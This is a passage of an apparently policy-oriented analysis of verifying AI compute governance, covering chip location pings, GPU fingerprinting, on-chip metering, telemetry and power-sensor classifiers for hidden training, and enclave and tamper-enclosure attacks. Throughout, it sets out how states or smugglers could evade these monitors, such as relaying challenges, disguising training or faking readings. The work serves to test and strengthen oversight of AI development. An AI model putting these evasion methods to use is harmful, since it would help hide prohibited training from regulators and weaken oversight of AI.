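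### A copied key answering for a moved chip

A correct and fast answer proves that something near the landmark holds the chip's key, and the verifier assumes that it is the chip. But if a prover extracted the key from a chip in Singapore, copied it onto an ordinary computer there, and shipped the chip to Shenzhen, the computer would still answer every challenge correctly and on time.

The attack fails without the key. A decoy computer in Singapore could forward each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen and pass back the answer, but the round trip would take at least 17 ms, and the landmark would detect the delay. As with any attestation, the check works only if the key stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system to resist advanced physical attacks, such as those using ion beams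 and laser microscopes.

This may still be enough to stop smugglers. IAPS thinks that combining timing with a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for nearly everyone except states. If every chip has its own key, a state that wants to move 30,000 chips has to extract 30,000 keys without breaking the chips. That would be a huge job if each extraction took a skilled team a week, but a much smaller one if the state found a flaw that let technicians extract keys routinely.

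Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical differences from other chips instead of by a key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the differences affect the timing of operations inside them. Their program makes the many small processors in a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, race to add one to a shared counter. Each processor records the number it finds there, which shows the order in which they reached the counter. The program repeats this many times, and the full list of numbers serves as a fingerprint because it varies from one GPU to another.

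If each chip had only one fingerprint, the prover could save it after the first check and send it again from anywhere. So the program takes a seed, a number that determines which parts of each processor run in each round and how long they wait before starting. Different seeds produce different fingerprints on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run the program with many random seeds and store the results. A landmark would later send one of those seeds that it had not used before, time the answer, and compare the fingerprint with the stored one.

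To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they stored eight of the ten fingerprints and used the other two as tests. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the program twice and used whichever result matched better, they identified the right chip every time. In a smaller test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were also clearly distinct.

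These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. If 1.2% of 100,000 honest chips failed a daily check, inspectors would get 1,200 false alarms a day. The paired runs had no errors, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could still be high enough to cause 1,500 false alarms a day. Telling 24 chips apart is also easier than telling a million apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the number of chips grows. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip has been shipped, switched off and on, run hot, or aged for several years.

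### The problem with a 2.9-second answer

A chip takes about 2.9 seconds to compute a fingerprint (*p* in the formula), while the signal spends only a few milliseconds traveling. If a prover can make the program run just 1% faster, it saves 29 ms, which is enough time for a signal to travel through fiber to a point 2,900 km away and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. With this speedup, a prover could therefore move the real chip to Shenzhen, leave a relay in Singapore to forward the seed, and still return the right fingerprint on time.

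A 1% speedup is a modest goal for a programmer with a state's resources, who could rewrite the code or run the chip above its rated speed. Running the chip faster might change the outcome of the races and spoil the fingerprint, but Tee and Happel did not test this. Ordinary variation in running time causes the same problem even when no one is cheating. The verifier would need to know the running time to within about 0.01% to achieve the 20-mile accuracy that CSET considers possible.

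The location and identity checks have to be a single timed test. If a fast signed ping checked location and a slow fingerprint checked identity, a decoy with a copied key could answer the ping, and the moved chip would still have time to compute the fingerprint. A shorter program would help a great deal, since a 1% speedup of a 29 ms program frees only enough time for 29 km of fiber. But a shorter program also takes fewer measurements, which would probably make it harder to tell chips apart.

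A prover might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprints without having the chip. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, and that inside knowledge of how GPUs work, which Nvidia has and they lack, would make it much easier. They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and holding some in reserve, so that a cheater who had beaten all the known ones would still risk facing a new one. This would work only for chips that had run the reserve programs before the prover took control of them. So far their method is at level 1, although they describe the attacks on it more clearly than most developers do.

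### The dispute over feasibility

In Washington, the argument is about whether chip companies can do this at all. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives, who put nothing in writing, had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America.

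Both statements could be true. Foster was talking about whether Nvidia could build the feature, and it evidently can, since it already collects location data from 100,000 chips. "Untested" is fair if it means untested against a determined attempt to cheat. The industry has sometimes blurred these two questions, even though a system that a foreign intelligence service could defeat might still catch a reseller in Malaysia.

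Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location doesn't reveal its use, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the objection about scale, although it has not settled whether tracking works on operators who resist. The objection about use still holds, and CSET also raises it.

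China, by contrast, objected that the chips might reveal or do too much. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Transformer suggests that the tracking bill had fueled Chinese concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely.

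In a timed challenge, the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. IAPS stresses that this lets owners prove a claim about their chips without giving anyone else the power to monitor them in other ways. But IAPS also suggests that regulators could disable or slow down chips whose location they cannot confirm, a kind of control that worries foreign buyers. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch. That may reassure American companies, but a Chinese official has no easy way to confirm that a firmware update from an American company adds only a location feature. Open-source software on the server does not reveal what is inside the chip.

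The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for chip bills that members of his committee wanted in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear from that brief report whether the Act is one of them.

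The Chip Security Act might not produce a large test of timed challenges even if Congress passes it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, reads the March version as offering roughly four ways to comply, including pings and periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Companies would need only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. CSET, on the other hand, favors letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one.

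### From export controls to a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test tools that later AI agreements could use. This is reasonable, and some of the results would carry over directly. A few years of operation would show how often chips fail the location check when their owners are complying, whether the landmarks stay reliable, and what tricks smugglers try. Even rough locations would be useful to inspectors, since an accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell them which city to visit. IAPS suggests looking for large clusters of active chips, such as those with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s), which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report.

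But export controls are easier to check this way than the example agreement would be. To enforce them, an official needs to know that a chip is outside China, and a chip in Singapore is about 2,000 km away from it. Under the example agreement, the verifier would need to know that a chip in China is still at its declared site, and timing cannot distinguish that site from a secret one across town, which might be 10 km away.

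Signal delay might still reveal a move over a longer distance. IAPS notes that if a chip's usual response time suddenly changes, someone may have moved it, although a new network route could have the same effect. A prover could hide the move by adding a few milliseconds of delay to every answer from the first day, then removing that delay when it moved the chip, so the landmark would measure no change.

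The landmarks would also have to be in the prover's territory. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing, so a landmark there could at best show that a chip in Beijing is within 950 km of Seoul. A closer landmark would depend on Chinese electricity, cables and government permission, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody moved or tampered with it. China would face the same difficulty with its landmarks in the United States. CSET's proposed operator, an independent body certified by BIS, would suit American export enforcement but would hardly satisfy China.

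Someone also has to record each chip's key or fingerprint before the prover can interfere with the chip. For exports, Nvidia can do this before the chip leaves the supply chain. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to register chips that had been in the other country for years and chips made by that country's own companies, and they could register only the chips they were shown.

Missed violations also have different consequences in export enforcement and under a treaty. Feldgoise says that export enforcement cannot prevent all smuggling and aims to disrupt large smuggling rings. A smuggler who gets caught can lose a business and go to prison, and most smugglers have no laboratory for extracting keys. A state can pay for one, and moving 30,000 chips undetected would give it enough computing power to break the example agreement. Years of success against smugglers would be weak evidence that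 the same checks would stop a state. A state would not even need to move any chips if it could train a secret model on the declared ones, which would stay in the declared building and answer every ping on time.

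## Chips that report their own use

To find out whether the declared chips are training a secret model, the verifier needs a record of what they have computed, and the most direct source is the chips themselves. A chip, or a small guarded processor beside it, could count operations, note which programs ran, sign the record with a secret key and send it to the verifier. To limit what it reveals, the record could be just one signed statement that no model trained on these chips has used more than 10²⁶ operations.

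### Counting operations across thousands of chips

Counting one chip's operations is fairly easy. Adding up a run that uses thousands of chips is harder, because each chip appears to be doing ordinary multiplication, and nothing on it shows which model the work belongs to. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to do it. Every AI chip gets an auxiliary processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. The processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each has done. When chip A sends data to chip B, A's list goes along. B's processor adds any chips missing from its own list, and where both lists have an entry for the same chip *s*, it keeps the larger number:

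$$L_B(s) \leftarrow \max\{L_A(s),\; L_B(s)\}$$

The size of the run is the sum of the entries. Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, it reports 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

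A prover could try to reset the count by bringing a half-trained model back into the system as if it were fresh data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that either an auditor could inspect large batches of incoming data or the system could hold them back for months. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and its results could not re-enter for three months, ten runs in a row would require more than two years of waiting. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter immediately, but the processor would log the amount.

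### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power use. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a cheater. Companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have also been working on software that uses secure enclaves to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. Petrie and Aarne point out that this makes the record hard to fake but does not stop a developer from running other software without recording it.

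On-chip metering designed for governance is still a proposal. Ansari describes one version in which thousands of security circuits across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new signed license to continue. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Having so many makes them hard to disable one by one, but they have no shared physical barrier against tampering.

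The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and the auxiliary processor, called a guarantee processor, inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. If anyone broke in, the device would erase its secret keys and, if the owner had agreed to it, destroy the AI chip. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties, such as several governments, had signed them.

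FlexHEG is also a proposal, although engineers have built a prototype of one part, which takes detailed power measurements. Petrie and Aarne wanted the full system ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years to deploy it widely. Replacing an existing part, such as the card that connects a server to the network, could be faster than redesigning the chip, but the new part would be easier to separate from the chip it is supposed to monitor.

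### Training disguised as other work

The example agreement limits training but not inference, so the verifier has to know what the chips' operations were for as well as how many there were. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) systematically tested whether a classifier can detect training when the operator disguises it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty that would depend on this kind of monitoring.

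The researchers read nine signals once a second from Nvidia's built-in monitoring: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. None of these signals exposes weights, code or training data, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. There were 867 training runs, including 421 that were disguised, 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. To classify the runs, they used a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

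The classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time to determine whether a chip was training, and was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. It was tested on new runs, but its training data usually included other runs of the same type.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, tried them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The last column of the table shows the results of a harder test, in which they left one family of disguises out of the training data and then tested the classifier on that family.

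| Round | Type of disguise | Caught by the existing classifier | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods or sharing work among chips | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Designing the disguise with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

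The low figure of 43% is for light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of a finished model. It matters less for a treaty about huge training runs than the 87% figure, which is for disguised training of a full model. Work spread over several chips was also easier to catch than work on one, because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of this multi-chip work, even when the disguise was unfamiliar.

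Rahman and Tajdari describe round five as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Between rival states, though, the prover might normally know the classifier. It would want to know what program was used to judge its chips, and Petrie and Aarne observe that some agreements would depend on the method being open. Keeping the classifier secret from a foreign intelligence service would be difficult anyway. The 99.6% figure comes from the multi-chip tests in round four, before the attackers knew the classifier.

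The best argument for the monitor is that a cheater can spread out or dilute the extra energy use of training but can't avoid it, because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. If training took up only a tenth of each chip's time, the run that takes 30,000 H100s three months would last more than two and a half years. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this makes such evasion uneconomical at the frontier. But the slowdown protects the verifier much less when the prover has a lot of spare computing power. A state with a million declared chips could in principle do the same computation in about a month using a tenth of their time.

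False alarms are a problem too. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a verifier watching 100,000 chips that were not training would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but a non-training job that resembles training will probably trigger the alarm repeatedly.

This is a strong level 2 demonstration by the standards set out earlier. The designers attacked their own system hard and have invited others to try. But they used at most eight chips in one machine and did not test attackers who write their own low-level chip code. More importantly, they assumed that the operator could not switch off, change or fake the readings. Otherwise, a prover could train whatever it liked while sending the verifier readings recorded during honest inference. Rahman and Tajdari say the remaining problem is hardware security. Solving it would require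 a protected path for the readings, signatures made with a key inside the hardware, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

### Why physical control favors the prover

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but the defenses on these chips may have to withstand a state that possesses the hardware, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recognize in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Companies designed secure enclaves, which Schneier calls critical to cloud computing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, to protect against a cloud provider's curious employees or hacked software, not against a provider with a laboratory for attacking chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current enclaves are not secure against physical attack and that users have to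 trust the manufacturer.

In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used a small device fitted to a server's memory to extract secrets the enclave was supposed to protect. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves, and its equipment cost less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the enclave in the server's main processor. With a stolen attestation key, a prover could sign a false activity report that looked genuine.

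The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are outside the scope of its enclaves' protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no countermeasures. This position is reasonable for their usual customers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an attacker would have to get into a guarded data center to install the device. Under a treaty, however, the attacker could be the prover, whose own guards protect the data center.

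A physical attack takes some work on each machine. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from an older AMD server processor. This type of flaw is more dangerous for a treaty, because a state that wanted to falsify reports from 30,000 chips might be able to repeat a software attack on all of them with little extra work.

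Repairing such weaknesses can be slow. *TEE Anchor* says that fixing the main cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changes to the processor hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that flawed security features in AI chips could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. They also find that companies appear to skip some important security practices when designing most high-performance chips, such as having leading outside experts attack the design. Testing by outside experts would be an inexpensive first step.

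### Seals and enclosures

A physical barrier might protect a chip that can't protect itself. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one also responds automatically, for example by erasing its keys. It might have a mesh of fine wires in its walls and trigger when a drill or probe changes the mesh's electrical properties.

Enclosures like these have protected bank and government encryption devices for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model, and an intelligence agency that broke one would be unlikely to announce it. Another enclosure, a prototype, detects intruders by measuring how radio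 waves behave inside it, but its developers had tested it only against metal probes. Researchers have also found that some Cold War seals can be defeated. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably get into the best current enclosures, and that nobody knows the cost per device.

AI chips are also harder to enclose than encryption devices. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Chips also break. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can't easily repair a machine they aren't allowed to open. Designers could seal in spare chips, or enclose each chip separately so that one failure wastes only one chip. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible, needing one to five years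 of work.

The enclosures do not have to be perfect, though, because a large violation requires tampering with many of them. Suppose that a prover has opened the enclosures of 30,000 out of 100,000 chips and that inspectors notice the damage only 10% of the time. Each randomly chosen enclosure then has a 3% chance of revealing the cheating. If inspectors check 100, the chance that at least one does is

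$$1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.1)^{100} \approx 95\%$$

This is a good reason to prefer tamper evidence, which Petrie and Aarne think would be simpler to build than an enclosure that destroys the chip. But the calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If a state develops a way to open and reseal the enclosures without leaving a trace the inspectors can see, checking ten thousand will not help. Red teams should therefore look for methods that work repeatedly, and report how long each opening takes.

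### The prover's fear of a hidden backdoor

The prover, by contrast, worries that a rival has secretly altered the device. Because the device monitors everything entering and leaving an AI chip, and may be able to shut the chip down, an altered one would make an effective spying tool or weapon. China's complaint about the H20 concerned much less than this. To ease this worry, the FlexHEG design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the prover still has to confirm that the device in its data center matches the published design.

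A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) says the risk is greatest during early design and manufacturing, long before most buyers see the chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues surveyed ways to catch tampering from design through manufacturing and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites this finding for a "high-capability adversary" and notes that nobody can patch such a flaw once the chip is in use. Ilhan and colleagues recommend that neutral authorities carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

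A guarantee processor is easier to check strictly than an AI chip because it can be small, simple and open source. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two give. One dishonest manufacturer could not then falsify a report, but two working together could, and a single bad processor might still be able to sabotage the chip. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state helping to develop the equipment could introduce a subtle weakness into the design and exploit it later.

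*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* both propose systems that do not need a chip that both sides trust. The institute's design needs guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment is wired correctly, but nobody has to examine the inside of a chip. The system would disclose only information that both sides had agreed on in advance, and confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

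### Attackers with AI tools

AI could help attackers or defenders find weaknesses in this equipment, but there is little direct evidence so far. *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses a language model to insert Trojans into chip designs and adapt them in response to a detector. *VeriChat* (2026) describes an AI assistant that helped a user find a Trojan that leaked an encryption circuit's secret key, though the user had no prior knowledge of the circuit. Both papers deal with chip designs before manufacturing, not finished AI chips in guarded enclosures.

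AI will probably help attackers more with software than with physical tampering. If a model finds a flaw in a meter's firmware, attackers may be able to use it against every copy of the meter, whereas physical tampering still requires someone to open each enclosure by hand. Defenders can use AI to check a design before it goes to the factory, but the hardware then stays in data centers for years while attackers' models keep improving. A rating that a device earned in 2026 may be unreliable by 2029, so an agreement would need regular red-team tests and money to replace equipment that fails them.

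Stored records give the verifier some advantage. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers over old activity logs, so a prover that fools today's monitor could still be caught by a later one. This could deter a state that cares about being caught eventually, but it would not warn anyone during the secret run, and it works only if the logs were accurate when recorded.

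## Power sensors and network taps outside the chip

A sensor outside the chip takes readings that never pass through the prover's silicon or software, so it does not depend on the prover's logs. The verifier can clamp a coil around a power cable, or put an antenna or a thermal camera beside a rack, without redesigning any chips. It can also tap the network cables and record the traffic in and out. The prover can still change what the chips do, but it would have to tamper with the sensor itself to fake the readings.

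### Recognizing training from a power cable

Different computations draw electricity in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether these patterns reveal when a chip is training an AI model. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 public language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work 97% of the time, even on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't include.

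They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, when light fine-tuning was mixed with inference. Adding a rule to detect the weight-update dip raised this to at least 98%. Light fine-tuning mixed with inference was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari, who used on-chip readings.

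A coil might reveal more than the prover agreed to share. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's architecture and weights from a chip's physical emissions, so a prover could reasonably regard a fast power probe as a spying device. A slower probe would presumably reveal less, and it may be enough for the classifier, which worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

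### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

A classifier learns from examples of cheating, so it may miss a disguise nobody thought of. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative, which is to record the chip doing its permitted work and raise an alarm whenever later readings differ. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this "signature check" on an H200 in November, again with a coil around the power cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model, trained it, did other work or sat idle. He trained the monitor only on recordings of declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling.

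Although the monitor was built without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, the chip switched between inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

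At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during the remaining half hour or so of text generation, but such a short test cannot rule out a rate of six an hour. The chip's normal behavior also varied from day to day. When the reference was a short recording from a single day, Kimpson's method wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation on other days, so inspectors would have to record the reference over several sessions.

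An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if the agreement requires the prover to declare all work, but inspectors would still have to find out what the work was.

The reference recording is the easiest part to attack. If inspectors forget to record a declared task, they will soon notice the false alarms. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if the prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without giving inspectors any sign of a problem. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden training run and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

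Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves and seeing whether it raises an alarm. The monitor in this case would have passed, because it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. Inspectors would need to disguise their test training as effectively as the operator does. Kimpson concludes that inspectors need reference recordings made while the operator cannot train. This is partly circular, since they would have to know what the chip was doing before they had a working tool for finding out.

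Both coil experiments are level 2 demonstrations on one chip. Kimpson did not adjust his disguises to beat the monitor, and he assumed the prover could not touch the coil.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A month earlier, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, had reached a much less encouraging result. They considered a prover that does its declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the saved energy for hidden work. The verifier knows that the declared work really ran, and has a perfect power meter. They asked how many hidden operations the prover could run before the total energy looked suspicious.

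Suppose the prover declares *N* operations. Depending on the data and the chip's settings, each one could honestly use anywhere between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub> of energy. The chip also uses some energy as overhead, even when it computes nothing. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest but inefficient run could have produced, which is *N* operations at *r*<sub>high</sub> plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheater does the declared work at *r*<sub>low</sub> and keeps the overhead to a minimum. If each hidden operation costs at least *r*<sub>hidden</sub>, the number of hidden operations is limited to

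$$N_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,N + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where Δ*E* is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead. The verifier can reduce the top of this fraction by learning more about the declared work, but the prover chooses what kind of hidden work to run.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A declared operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The hidden operation that used the least energy, on 8-bit numbers, used 0.51 picojoules. The overhead varied by about 41 watts.

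In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Doing that work with less energy leaves enough for hidden operations equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 0.90 of the chip's capacity. The slack in the overhead adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining 58% of the chip's time, and it can, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). The power meter therefore can't rule out hidden work amounting to 1.16 times the operations the chip could have performed doing only declared work.

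The 1.16 figure is an upper limit, and a real cheater may not be able to minimize every source of energy use at once. To test what a cheater could achieve, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a cheating job that used the same total energy. The cheating job hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity behind declared work that used only 0.22, so the chip did nearly twice as much hidden work as declared. The true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

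Further information or assumptions can lower the upper limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of chip capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs as much as the realistic AI work measured | 0.071 |
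| The chip stays in use, so its overhead never drops to that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

These conditions are hard to meet. Running the work again helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. No available method can establish the clock speed reliably, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The third row is based on only two versions of one layer from a real language model. It is reasonable to exclude the operations that used the least energy, though, because they only multiplied zeros.

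If the same fractions held for 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, a prover that hid 0.41 of the chips' capacity could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks. Even at 0.059, it would take only about six and a half months. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that anyone could train a frontier model with 8-bit arithmetic, so some of these figures are too pessimistic. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66. But they took their energy readings from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would give a cheater more room to hide work.

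### Why both results can be right

The signature check detected nearly all hidden training, but the energy bound could miss a very large amount of it. The results differ because the signature check compares the detailed pattern of the current, sampled about 200,000 times a second, with the pattern of declared work, while the energy bound uses only total energy. Two jobs can use the same total energy and still produce different current patterns.

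The cheater also had more freedom in the energy study, where it could choose the data, number format and clock speed that suited it best. In the signature experiment, the disguises were fixed in advance, and the declared work was three activities of one small model. A more adaptable cheater might therefore beat the signature check, though the energy-matched job might still fail it. Neither paper tests the energy-matched job against the signature check, which is the obvious next experiment.

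Power sensors will therefore be more useful if a treaty restricts what the chips may do. Inspectors could record most of the normal power patterns of a data center that serves one model. A cloud company whose thousands of customers keep changing their software would have far more patterns, and a cheater's power use would need to resemble only one of them.

### Metering a whole data center

A verifier may not want to install and guard 100,000 coils. A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler, but it would measure the combined power use of all the jobs inside. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), propose looking for the rhythm of training in that combined signal. Chips that train a model together compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once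 a second. Inference requests from customers arrive irregularly, so they don't produce this rhythm.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its pitch changes. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Two readings a second were enough, provided the meter averaged each over no more than half a second.

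They also tested eight disguises at various strengths, in 46 combinations. The method caught at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. Only varying the amount of work drastically from one training step to the next hid most of the training. The strongest version of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but a frontier run lasts for weeks. By combining the results over a day, the method caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with about one false alarm per thousand honest runs. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others.

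This disguise makes training less efficient, though it doesn't slow the chips down. In tests on a very small model, Kimpson and colleagues found that a cheating prover needed 93% more computation to get the same result. Even a prover with enough spare chips for the extra computation would have to hide nearly twice as many operations.

All the power data in this study is simulated, because companies don't share measurements of whole data centers. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real data. False alarms could be more common at a real site, where some inference jobs and the chips' own power controls make power use rise and fall at regular intervals. The method also doesn't reveal the size of a run, so it would flag small runs that are legal under the example agreement.

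A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. Operators might install one for innocent reasons, since rapid swings in demand cause problems for the power grid. The verifier could move the meter to the chips' side of the battery, but would have to negotiate access further inside the building.

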